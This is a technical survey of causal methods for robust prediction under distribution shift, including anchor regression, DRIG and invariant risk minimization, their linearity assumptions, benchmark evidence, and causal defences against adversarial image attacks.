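At a confidence level of 95 percent, the method guarantees that the probability of returning one or more inputs that are not direct causes is at most 5 percent. This holds because the set of all direct causes passes its test with a probability of at least 95 percent, and whenever it passes, the method can return only members of that set. The same argument works for nonlinear equations if the test is valid.

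The standard test also assumes linearity, because it compares linear regressions with Gaussian noise. A second theorem assumes linear Gaussian equations and gives conditions under which the method finds all the direct causes. One sufficient condition is that, for every input, some environment intervenes on that input alone and sets it to a value other than its usual mean.

The guarantee covers the selection of false causes but not prediction error, so if the method returns two of three direct causes, a predictor based on those two may still fail in a new environment. The method is also conservative. In 100 simulated linear settings, it kept the rate of false selections within 5 percent, while every alternative reached 40 percent or more in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that uses non-Gaussian noise.

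If someone intervenes on Y itself, or a hidden common cause affects Y and its direct causes, the true set of direct causes may fail the test. Often every other set fails too, and the method then identifies no direct causes. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows hidden common causes and only requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression cannot estimate the coefficients in this version, and a brute-force search for them takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even the basic method has to test about a million subsets for 20 inputs.

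### Protecting against shifts of limited size

Someone who knows the direct causes may still not want to rely on them alone, because this doubled the training error in the example. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. An anchor is an observed variable, such as the hospital or the year, that affects the other variables without being affected by them. The model is

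V = BV + ε + MA,

where V contains the inputs, the label and any hidden variables, B contains the weights of the arrows between them, ε is noise, and the matrix M describes how the anchors A shift each variable. In a new environment, some other shift v replaces MA. B and the distribution of the noise stay the same, and v must be independent of the noise.

Let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction error for coefficients b, and let P_A r be the part of it that a linear regression on the anchors can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

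E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

If the anchor records which environment each data point comes from, the anchor regression loss equals the average variance of the residual r within environments plus γ times the average of its squared within-environment means (Londschien, 2026, *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*). Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors that are too high on average in one environment, such as a hospital, and too low in another.

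Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every b, the objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The symbol ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The shifts may therefore go in any direction in which the anchors moved the training data, up to √γ times as far as the anchors typically moved it. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to hospitals, assuming that a new hospital differs from the others in ways similar to how they differ from each other, but possibly more strongly.

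The proof uses linearity at the first step. In a linear SCM, the prediction error is a weighted sum of noise and shifts, r = wᵀ(ε + v), where w contains the total effect of each variable's shift on r. Since v is independent of the noise, which has mean zero,

E[r²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + E[(wᵀv)²].

The first term is the same in every environment and equals the first part of the objective. The second is at most γ times its training average, which the penalty measures. If the equations were nonlinear, the effect of a shift would depend on its size and on the noise, so we could not infer the effect of larger shifts from the small ones in training.

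In the X-ray example, suppose a = 1 everywhere, but each hospital's machine adds a constant A, either 1 or −1, to the brightness, so X₂ = Y + A + W. Anchor regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the rest. The table shows the errors when a new machine adds a different constant.

| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | Constant 0 | Constant √5 ≈ 2.24 | Constant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
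| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1/7 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| X₁ only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 5, the theorem covers constants up to √5, and the error in that range never exceeds 0.86. The predictor beats X₁ alone for constants up to about 3.46. To see why, write k for the weight on X₂ and s for the constant. The error is then

1 − 2k + k²(2 + s²).

The benefit of using X₂ grows in proportion to its weight, but the damage from the shift grows with the square of the weight. A small enough weight therefore always helps if s is bounded, and the weight should be zero only if s may be arbitrarily large. The causal predictor is the best choice in that case, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider it too conservative for most other cases.

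Anchors may also affect Y or a hidden common cause, and then the causal predictor can be worse at any distance. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' models, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise.

Knowing the true causal effect does not protect a predictor against shifts in an unobserved variable. In this example, the unobserved variable H and the noises have variance 1. A predictor that uses the causal coefficient of X, which is 1, has an error of 5 however far X shifts. If only H shifts, by t, the error becomes 5 + 4t². Least squares, with a coefficient of 5/3, then has an error of about 3.2 + 1.8t², which is lower for every t.

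The theorem does not cover the machine that reverses light and dark. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the proof relies on shifts being independent of the noise. Changing a from 1 to −1 adds −2Y to X₂, and this shift depends on the noise in Y. Anchor regression therefore covers shifts that are added to a variable independently of the noise, but not changes to the weight of an arrow.

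Rare, large shifts can require a large γ. Suppose 90 percent of hospitals shift one input by 1 in either direction, and the other 10 percent shift a second input by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so covering the rare shifts requires γ to be at least 10. This also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never occurred, so it reduces accuracy in the 90 percent of hospitals with small shifts. Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst tenth of environments, which covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. The corresponding theorem is also exact, but it assumes average noise, so a hospital with unusually noisy data could have a larger error than the bound even if the theorem covers its shift.

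### Changes in the noise

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on differences in averages. Suppose less precise machines in a second hospital add extra noise with mean 0 and variance 4 to X₂. The average prediction error is zero in both hospitals, so the penalty is zero and the weight on X₂ is 1/4 for every γ.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the method to such cases. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimises

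R₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)),

where Rₑ(b) is the mean squared error in environment e, and the weights ωₑ sum to 1. Environment 0 is a reference environment whose noise is no larger than that of any other environment in any direction. With equal weights, DRIG lowers the weight on X₂ to 1/(2 + 2γ), or 1/12 at γ = 5. If a new hospital adds noise with a variance of 10, DRIG's error is 0.92, while anchor regression's is 1.25 and that of X₁ is 1.

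In the theorem for DRIG, all environments share the same linear equations, and only the noise changes. The objective equals the largest error over all noise vectors v with

E[vvᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Sₑ − S₀),

where Sₑ = E[εₑεₑᵀ] contains the average squares and products of the noise in environment e. Linearity enters as before, because r is a weighted sum of the noise terms. Yang and colleagues note that one can train a nonlinear predictor with the same objective, but that the theorem does not extend to it.

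With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions. DRIG can protect against shifts in all directions if the noise in every variable grows. The noise terms may also depend on one another, which allows hidden common causes. In principle, DRIG's theorem even covers a change in a, because X₂ = −Y + W is the same as X₂ = Y + (W − 2Y), with the bracket as the new noise. But the bound excludes any such change if the training environments differ only in the noise of X₂. If they add equally large, independent noise to all three variables, γ times the average extra variance must be at least 8.9 to cover a = −1. The theorem can therefore cover a reversed machine, but only along with a very large set of other changes, and protecting against all of them reduces accuracy.

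As γ goes to infinity, DRIG's coefficients approach the causal ones if the environments include interventions on all inputs and none on Y or hidden variables. The robustness theorem does not require this condition, so predicting well under bounded changes is easier than identifying causes.

### Learning an invariant representation

In anchor regression and DRIG, the inputs are variables of the causal graph. This makes little sense for pixels, which do not cause one another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead look for a representation Φ(X), computed from the inputs, for which a single final predictor w is optimal in every training environment. Among all such pairs, they choose the one with the lowest total error:

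minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

This problem is hard to solve, so in practice they fix w at the number 1 and minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is zero if multiplying the predictions by a constant cannot reduce the error in any environment. For squared error, this means the product of the prediction and its error averages zero in each environment.

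In the X-ray example, let a be 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The predictor X₁ meets the condition in both, while (X₁ + X₂)/2 fails it when a = 2. However, (X₂ − X₁)/2 also meets the condition in both. Its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, the same total as for X₁. The objective is therefore the same for both predictors, although the error of (X₂ − X₁)/2 rises to 6.5 at a = −1. A third environment with a different value of a solves the problem, because for any predictor that gives X₂ some weight, the condition is a quadratic equation in a and can hold for at most two values.

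The linear theorem generalises this. It assumes that

Y = cᵀZ₁ + noise
X = S(Z₁, Z₂),

where Z₁ contains the causes of Y, the noise has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, and the matrix S mixes the hidden variables Z₁ and Z₂ into the observed inputs. Some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X. Z₂ may depend on the noise in any way, as an effect of Y would. Under these assumptions, a linear representation that gives an invariant predictor in the training environments does so in all valid environments, if the training environments are in "linear general position".

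That condition requires the environments to differ in enough independent ways, and their number to exceed

d − r + d/r,

where d is the number of inputs and r the number of independent directions that Φ keeps. With 100 inputs, this means more than 199 environments if Φ keeps one direction, and more than 52 if it keeps 50. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. It asks for more than three environments in the X-ray example, where three are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic themselves, because two environments often sufficed in their experiments.

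This proof depends on linearity. Each environment acts as an equation that removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this almost always works for linear representations, but they could not formulate and prove a nonlinear version.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid using several environments by reweighting the data from one. If Y is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the causal predictor's average squared error is the same for high and low predictions, so they penalise predictors for which it differs. This method cannot find the causal predictor in the X-ray example if the noise is Gaussian, because the average squared error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is also the same for high and low predictions, and is smaller.

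### Where the linear equations are needed

The theorems make different assumptions about the causal graph of the data.

| Method | What may change | How far | Hidden common causes | Where linearity enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Everything except the equation and noise of Y | Any distance, if the method finds all direct causes | Not between Y and its direct causes, except in an extension | The standard test, and the proof that the method finds all causes |
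| Anchor regression | Additive shifts of any variable that the anchors shifted | √γ times the typical training shift | Allowed, and they may shift | The error is a weighted sum of noise and shifts |
| DRIG | Means and variances of the noise in any variable | γ times the average extra noise in training | Allowed, and they may shift | The error is a weighted sum of noise terms |
| Invariant risk minimization | Everything except the mean of Y given its causes (its noise variance may change within limits) | Any distance | Not between Y and its causes | The mixing, the representation and the count of environments |

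A linear predictor can have a worst-case guarantee even if the process behind the data is not linear. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for two training environments, assuming only that the variables have finite variances. The mean squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the average squares and products of the variables, so bounding these averages also bounds the error. The guarantee covers every distribution whose averages stay within the training average plus γ times a measure of the difference between the two environments. It requires no reference environment or causal graph.

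The weaker assumptions make the guarantee harder to apply. A hospital that plans to replace its X-ray machines knows what will change in the causal graph, but not how the averages will change. A linear SCM predicts the change in the averages from the change in the graph, but if the true equations are nonlinear, the prediction may be wrong even though the theorem still holds. The hospital could measure the averages directly, but some of them involve Y, so it would need labelled data from the new machines.

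## What happens to the guarantees when the relations are nonlinear

A predictor can use the right cause and still fail badly if its equation has the wrong form. Let Y = X² + U, where U is independent noise with variance 1 and X follows a standard normal distribution in training. X is the only cause of Y. The best linear predictor is the constant 1, because Y has the same average at X and −X. Its mean squared error is 3. If the mean of X moves to 3 and nothing else changes, the average of Y rises to 10 and the constant's error rises to 120, while the error of the true equation stays at 1.

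In the new setting, the best linear predictor would be 6X − 8, which again has an error of 3. The best line therefore depends on where X lies, even though the causal relation is the same everywhere. Someone who ran linear invariant causal prediction on both settings would find different coefficients and reject X, the true cause.

A flexible learner solves only part of the problem. Suppose it learns the curve perfectly between −3 and 3, where 99.7 percent of the training data lie. If the mean of X then shifts to 3, half of the new data lie above that range, and the error on those points depends on how the learner extends the curve past 3.

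| Predictor | Error, mean of X = 3 | Error, mean of X = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True equation | 1 | 1 |
| Correct up to 3, then a straight line with the same slope | 2.5 | 139 |
| Correct up to 3, then constant | 30 | 931 |
| Best linear fit from training | 120 | 1,443 |

Knowing the cause thus protects a predictor only if its equation is also known over the new range.

### Predicting outside the training range

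Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when the training data determine a good predictor for new settings. They allow hidden variables that affect both X and Y, and assume that the data determine the causal function f, the part of the equation for Y that depends on X, within the training range. If the interventions keep X inside that range, the data also determine the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, however nonlinear f is. This result also requires that the interventions either preserve how the hidden variables influence X or include at least one that removes this influence.

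If f can be any continuous function, we cannot guarantee a near-optimal worst-case error outside the training range. For every predictor, some causal model fits the training distribution exactly but makes the predictor's worst-case error exceed the best possible by an arbitrarily large amount. More data from the same range cannot help, because the theorem already assumes we know the training distribution perfectly.

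To predict further out, we have to restrict f. If f is a polynomial of known degree, its values on an interval determine it everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues also propose a method, NILE, which fits a smooth curve inside an interval and continues it as a straight line outside. In the X² example, a straight continuation works well for the smaller shift but not for the larger one. We cannot tell in advance from the training data whether it will work, because they contain almost nothing from the region outside the interval.

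A limit on the slope of f gives a weaker guarantee. If the slope never exceeds K in absolute value and the new inputs lie at most δ outside the training range, two functions that agree inside the range can differ by at most 2Kδ outside it, since one may rise at slope K while the other falls at slope −K. The worst-case error exceeds the best possible one by at most 4K²δ², provided that every intervention removes the hidden variables' influence on X. With K = 2, this bound is 4 at a distance of 0.5 and 400 at a distance of 5.

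Anchor regression is hard to extend for a related reason. Suppose the anchor is the year, and the data cover 2015 to 2020. We can infer from the data the direction in which X will shift by 2030 if the year affects X linearly, but not if it acts through an unknown continuous function. Christiansen and colleagues prove that in the latter case, when hidden variables affect both X and Y, any predictor other than the causal function can have an arbitrarily large error, even if the equation for Y is linear.

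### Invariance that holds only in training

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires one final predictor to be optimal in every training environment. In the paper's model, a label y, either 1 or −1, is related to two kinds of hidden features. Invariant features have the same relation to y in every environment, while environmental features have one that varies. Both kinds have Gaussian noise, and some function maps them to the observed input.

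If that function is linear, the best IRM solution uses only the invariant features when there are more environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, it generally uses environmental features too. Data with 100 environmental features would therefore require 101 environments. The original linear theorem gave only a sufficient number of environments, whereas this one also shows that IRM fails below the threshold.

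Suppose two environmental features average 2y and y in one hospital, and y and 2y in another, with a noise variance of 1 in both. Their sum averages 3y in both hospitals, so the same weight on it is best in both, and it satisfies the IRM condition. Using the sum also lowers the training error, so a predictor that includes it does better on the IRM objective than one that uses the invariant features alone. In a third hospital, where the averages are −2y and y, the sum averages −y and makes the predictions worse.

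In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant only near the training data. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each class in each environment, large enough to contain almost all training points. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the predictor is the same as one trained in the ordinary way to minimise average error.

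With 100 environmental features and balls whose radius is √2 times the typical distance of a point from its centre, fewer than 4 in a million training points fall outside the balls, and the IRM penalty shrinks with the square of that share. But if the environmental features of a new environment have sufficiently different averages, nearly all of its points fall outside, and the predictor is no more robust than one produced by ordinary training. If the correlations between environmental features and labels also reverse strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies at least about 97.5 percent of inputs. The same construction works against several related objectives, such as those that penalise differences in error between environments.

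The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A network may not easily learn to switch so abruptly at the edge of the balls. The result still rules out a general guarantee based on a low training penalty, because the penalty hardly depends on what the predictor does outside the balls.

The construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* They found a failure that does not depend on low overlap. Let Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is a copy of Y that flips with probability 0.1 in every environment, and X₂ is a copy that flips with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. This simplifies a well-known task in which X₁ stands for the shape of a handwritten digit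 and X₂ for its colour.

The ideal form of IRM allows any function as the final predictor, but the practical form allows only multiplication by a constant. The table gives each method's predictions for X₁ = 1 and its losses, where the loss is half the mean squared error.

| Method | Prediction if X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
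| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on the unstable X₂ even more than ordinary training does. Its predictor satisfies the practical condition for every value of β, so adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 does not change the result. A nonlinear final predictor would reveal the problem that the linear restriction hides. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so no single prediction for this case is optimal in both.

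When Kamath, Tangella and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, practical IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. With the probabilities from the original IRM experiments, IRM was clearly better. They also show that exact invariance is fragile. In an example where X₁ flips with probability 0.25 in three environments, the exact condition leads to the right predictor. If random sampling shifts these rates slightly, to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, the condition selects only the constant 0. A penalty of moderate strength can tolerate such deviations, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

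Ideal IRM has a better guarantee. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of the quantities that distinguish the environments, then almost any two environments are enough to find every invariant predictor. Analytic functions are so smooth that a small piece determines the whole. The corresponding theorem for the practical form requires a continuous range of environments.

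### Repairs and their assumptions

One way to keep the linear guarantees is to find new variables for which the relations are linear. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) assumes that some function φ turns the inputs X into variables Z that form a linear SCM with Y. Its method trains an autoencoder to recover Z from the inputs and the environment labels. It then applies DRIG, the linear method that protects against bounded changes in the noise, to the learned variables.

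The autoencoder only has to recover Z up to an invertible linear map and a constant, because the linear predictor can compensate for both. DRIG's formula for the worst-case error then applies exactly. No other function of X, linear or nonlinear, has a lower worst-case error if the noise and the shifts also have elliptical distributions, such as Gaussians, and the shifts change the average of Y only through Z.

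These assumptions exclude the X² example. Setting Z = X² makes the equation for Y linear, but raising X by 3 then raises Z by 6X + 9. That shift depends on X, and the theorem requires shifts that are independent of the noise. The autoencoder is also trained without Y, so the first step does not test whether Y is linear in the learned variables.

Sola and colleagues tested the method on data from human cells in which experimenters had suppressed individual genes. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using 11,485 reference samples and ten training environments with 100 to 500 samples each. The test environments were interventions on genes outside this group. The method generally had lower errors than IRM and ordinary neural networks, especially at settings that protect against larger shifts. However, they did not compare it with DRIG applied directly to the nine genes,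 so we do not know how much the nonlinear step contributed.

Other repairs also depend on assumptions about hidden variables or the form of the noise. Lu and colleagues' nonlinear version of IRM first recovers hidden variables and then looks for the direct causes of the label among them, so it works only if the data identify those variables. Engression, a regression method by Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that the noise enters before the nonlinear function is applied, as in Y = g(X + η). If X never exceeds 3 in training but η can reach 1, the training data contain values of g for arguments up to 4. Engression does not help in the X² example, where the noise enters after squaring.

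### Do causal predictors transfer better in practice?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, the first large comparison, which tested 14 training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. No method, including IRM, consistently beat ordinary training. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the gains in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

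Newer methods do somewhat better. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and models must classify images in a style missing from their training data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8 percent for ordinary training, 81.1 for IRM, 85.5 for a later method called Fishr and 87.3 for a method that combines several expert networks. For language models, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried seven remedies on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The remedies changed accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, although the gap to close was 8.4 points.

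Images have no obvious list of causes, so these comparisons test training methods rather than the idea of predicting from causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested that idea on 16 tasks using tabular data about people, covering health, employment, education, benefits and politics. For each task, they drew on published research to choose a strict set of inputs that almost certainly cause the outcome. A broader set added inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, even if it may also affect them. They trained many kinds of models, most of them nonlinear, and tested them on new groups of people.

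In the diabetes task, for instance, models had to predict the diagnosis for people of a different race from those in the training data. The strict set had 4 of the 25 inputs, including education and former smoking. The broader set had 17, including obesity and diet. Six inputs were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were more accurate than those that used only causes, on both familiar and new groups. The broader causal set also did better than the strict one. Restricting models to causes did not reduce the accuracy they lost on new groups, and adding effects of the outcome to the strict set improved accuracy there. IRM and similar methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight tasks, usually performed about as well as ordinary models that used one of the causal sets. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed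 to run or chose inputs that worked no better than the broader set.

As Nastl and Hardt stress, this does not contradict the theory. The theorem says that predicting from the direct causes gives the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions, but these groups may have differed only mildly. The theorem also requires all direct causes, while the strict set for hospital mortality contained only 5 of 7,491 inputs. But missing causes cannot easily explain the whole result, because the broader set contained 1,445 inputs and predictions from it were still worse than predictions from all 7,491.

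The main objection, made by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that ordinary training wins on many popular benchmarks because they do not contain the shifts they are meant to test. On such benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on new data. We would expect this pattern to break down if models relied on correlations that became harmful in the new data. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a useful test only if non-causal correlations with the label reverse or become much weaker in the new data.

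Averages can also hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of examples where higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on new data. Large pretrained models may also have already seen images similar to those in the tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and suggests that pretraining data may make the tests too easy.

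These criticisms weaken the case against causal methods, but they do not show that causal methods would outperform the alternatives on better benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets where these methods succeed. That seems fair for claims about typical shifts. But if a hospital expects a particular input's correlation with the outcome to reverse, an average over 16 other tasks is weak evidence against leaving out that input.

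### What a robust agent must have learned

Causal knowledge may also be necessary for robustness if the range of shifts is wide enough. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under a wide range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generated its data.

The agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number measuring how good the result is. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own. The shifts are local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a fixed value or reversing it. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs at random with given probabilities.

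If the agent has no regret under any of these mixtures, its decisions determine the causal graph and all probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph.

The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a patient received drug 1 with probability p and drug 2 otherwise, and surgery helps after drug 1 but harms after drug 2. If a perfect doctor recommends surgery only when p exceeds 0.25, the expected benefit after drug 1 must be three times the expected harm after drug 2. Since the utility function is known, enough such comparisons reveal the probabilities in the causal model.

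The theorem assumes that every variable has finitely many values, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Knowing the shift makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes with unknown shifts must have learned at least as much. The theorem also leaves out a negligible set of finely tuned environments and tasks where the decision affects the utility by changing the environment. It therefore covers classification but not a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

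The most demanding assumption concerns the range of shifts. A binary variable allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, reversing it, setting it to 0 and setting it to 1. If these can be combined freely, 20 binary variables allow about 10¹² combinations, even before mixing them. Nastl and Hardt's models faced far fewer shifts, so they could transfer well without learning a causal model.

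An agent with a causal model can also predict from variables that are not causes. In the X-ray example, an agent that knows the new machine reverses light and dark can use its causal model to flip the sign of the X-ray's weight, predicting with (X₁ − X₂)/2 instead of (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is then 0.5 at both hospitals, compared with 1 when it uses the cause alone.

The theorem does not require the causal model to be linear, so the model can contain any interaction, including exclusive-or. The theorem also concerns the causal graph of the data, which a network could store in any form, including one that nobody can read from its activations.

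Richens and Everitt argue that an interpretable causal model can be extracted from a sufficiently robust agent, and they tested this in 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden binary variables. But their procedure uses the agent's decisions under many interventions rather than its neurons. Someone must also know which variables to intervene on, which is often the hardest part when the data are images or text.

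## Causal accounts of adversarial examples

If a network relies on features that merely correlate with the label, the correlation can fail in data from a new hospital, and an attacker can break it deliberately. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore presents reliance on causal features as a single defence against both distribution shift and adversarial examples. This defence works against only some attacks.

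### How style becomes linked to the label

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, base their defence on this causal graph of the data:

Y ← C → X ← S.

The content C, such as the shape of a cat, determines the label Y. C and the style S, such as the lighting and the background, produce the image X. C and S are independent, so style alone gives no information about the label.

Given the image, however, style and label become dependent. Suppose C and S are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, Y equals C, and the "image" is the single number X = C + S. If X = 1, exactly one of C and S is 1, so S = 0 implies Y = 1. The same happens whenever we know a common effect of two independent causes.

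Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that networks learn this association between style and label, and that attackers exploit it. In their full graph, the network receives X + E, where the perturbation E depends on the image, the label and the network's weights. Setting E = 0 gives natural data, while an attack replaces the equation for E with one that maximises the network's error. The attacker changes how style and label are associated in the perturbed images, but leaves the style unchanged because people would notice.

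However, a network that uses this association is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose an image has two pixels,

X₁ = 0.1C + S
X₂ = S,

where C is either 1 or −1, S can take any value, and Y = C. The predictor 10(X₁ − X₂) uses the second pixel to subtract the style from the first, so it always equals C and no intervention on S can fool it. But if C = −1, an attacker who raises X₁ by 0.1 and lowers X₂ by 0.1 changes the output from −1 to 1. No other classifier would be safe from such changes either, because the same altered image could have come from either class. The weakness comes from the small size of the content signal, and ignoring style would not remove it.

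### Three defences

CausalAdv is designed to make the relation between style and label the same in attacked and natural images. A deep network computes a representation r of the image. One linear map extracts the content from r and predicts the label, and another extracts the style from the directions perpendicular to those the first map uses. A second linear classifier predicts the label from the style plus random noise. Training reduces both classifiers' errors on attacked images, and optionally on natural ones.

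The linear maps guarantee that content and style are independent only if r is Gaussian and "perpendicular" is defined using r's covariance. Otherwise, content and style can be uncorrelated but still dependent, as a standard normal variable and its square are. Zhang, Gong and colleagues leave nonlinear maps to future work.

Without the style term, one version of CausalAdv is ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images and recomputes the attacks as the network changes. Another version becomes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Comparing each version with its counterpart therefore shows what the style term adds. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for these methods and for CausalIB, another causal defence. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixel values in the direction that increases the network's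 error. Over 20 steps, it can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training method | Network | Natural images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 83.6% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial training with CausalAdv | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| TRADES with CausalAdv | ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 54.6% |
| Information bottleneck | AlexNet | 91.9% | 22.8% |
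| CausalIB | AlexNet | 91.8% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial training | AlexNet | 85.4% | 61.2% |

CausalAdv raises the accuracy of adversarial training under attack by 2.5 points but lowers its accuracy on natural images by 3.1 points. It raises the accuracy of TRADES under attack by about one point, with almost no loss on natural images. Nearly all the robustness comes from training on attacked images, which does not need a causal graph.

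The deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA, relies more on its causal graph. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume that three variables cause the image: the label Y, manipulations M such as shifting or rotating a digit, and all other causes Z, such as handwriting. They count an attack as valid only if it intervenes on M and so leaves the equation for the image unchanged. Neural networks represent the equations, so the model does not assume linearity.

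Deep CAMA learns to generate images from the three variables and classifies a new image by choosing the label that makes it most probable. It can also adapt to unlabelled test images by retraining only the parts that process M. After it adapted to horizontally shifted digits, its accuracy on vertically shifted ones improved as well. An ordinary network trained on one kind of shift became less accurate on the other.

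Zhang, Zhang and Li also tested on handwritten digits attacked with PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Adaptation raised accuracy by a further 20 to 40 points. But the causal account does not explain this gain, because both attacks depend on the label and the network, while M in the model depends on neither. Zhang, Zhang and Li write that their design excludes gradient-based attacks.

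CausalIB, by Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, uses a third graph, in which style affects both X and Y. The equations are linear:

X = aS + bR + U₁
Y = cX + dS + U₂.

R is noise that the method adds to the network's internal features. It serves as an instrumental variable, meaning it is independent of S and affects Y only through X. If R changes while everything else stays the same, the style terms cancel, and the change in Y divided by the change in X equals c. CausalIB penalises differences in this ratio across noise values. It combines this penalty with an information bottleneck, which trains a network to discard information it does not need for the label.

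The cancellation requires linear equations. If instead Y = X·S, the ratio equals S, so the estimate contains the style that the instrument should remove. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a linear causal model cannot be accurate in every case, because deep networks are highly nonlinear.

Hua and colleagues also define Y as the network's prediction, but a network computes its prediction from the image alone, so the graph should not have a separate arrow from style to Y. If Y were the true label instead, noise inside the network could not affect it. The equations therefore mix up the network's graph with the graph of the data. The penalty may still help by making the network respond more regularly to noise, but for a single feature it allows any linear response, however steep. The two-pixel predictor was vulnerable because its slope was steep.

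CausalIB improves on the information bottleneck alone and keeps more accuracy on natural images than adversarial training does, but its accuracy under PGD is 25 points lower. The 61.2 percent for adversarial training is surprisingly high, because Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured only 51.9 percent for a more modern network with the same limit on pixel changes. Hua and colleagues may have used a weaker version of PGD.

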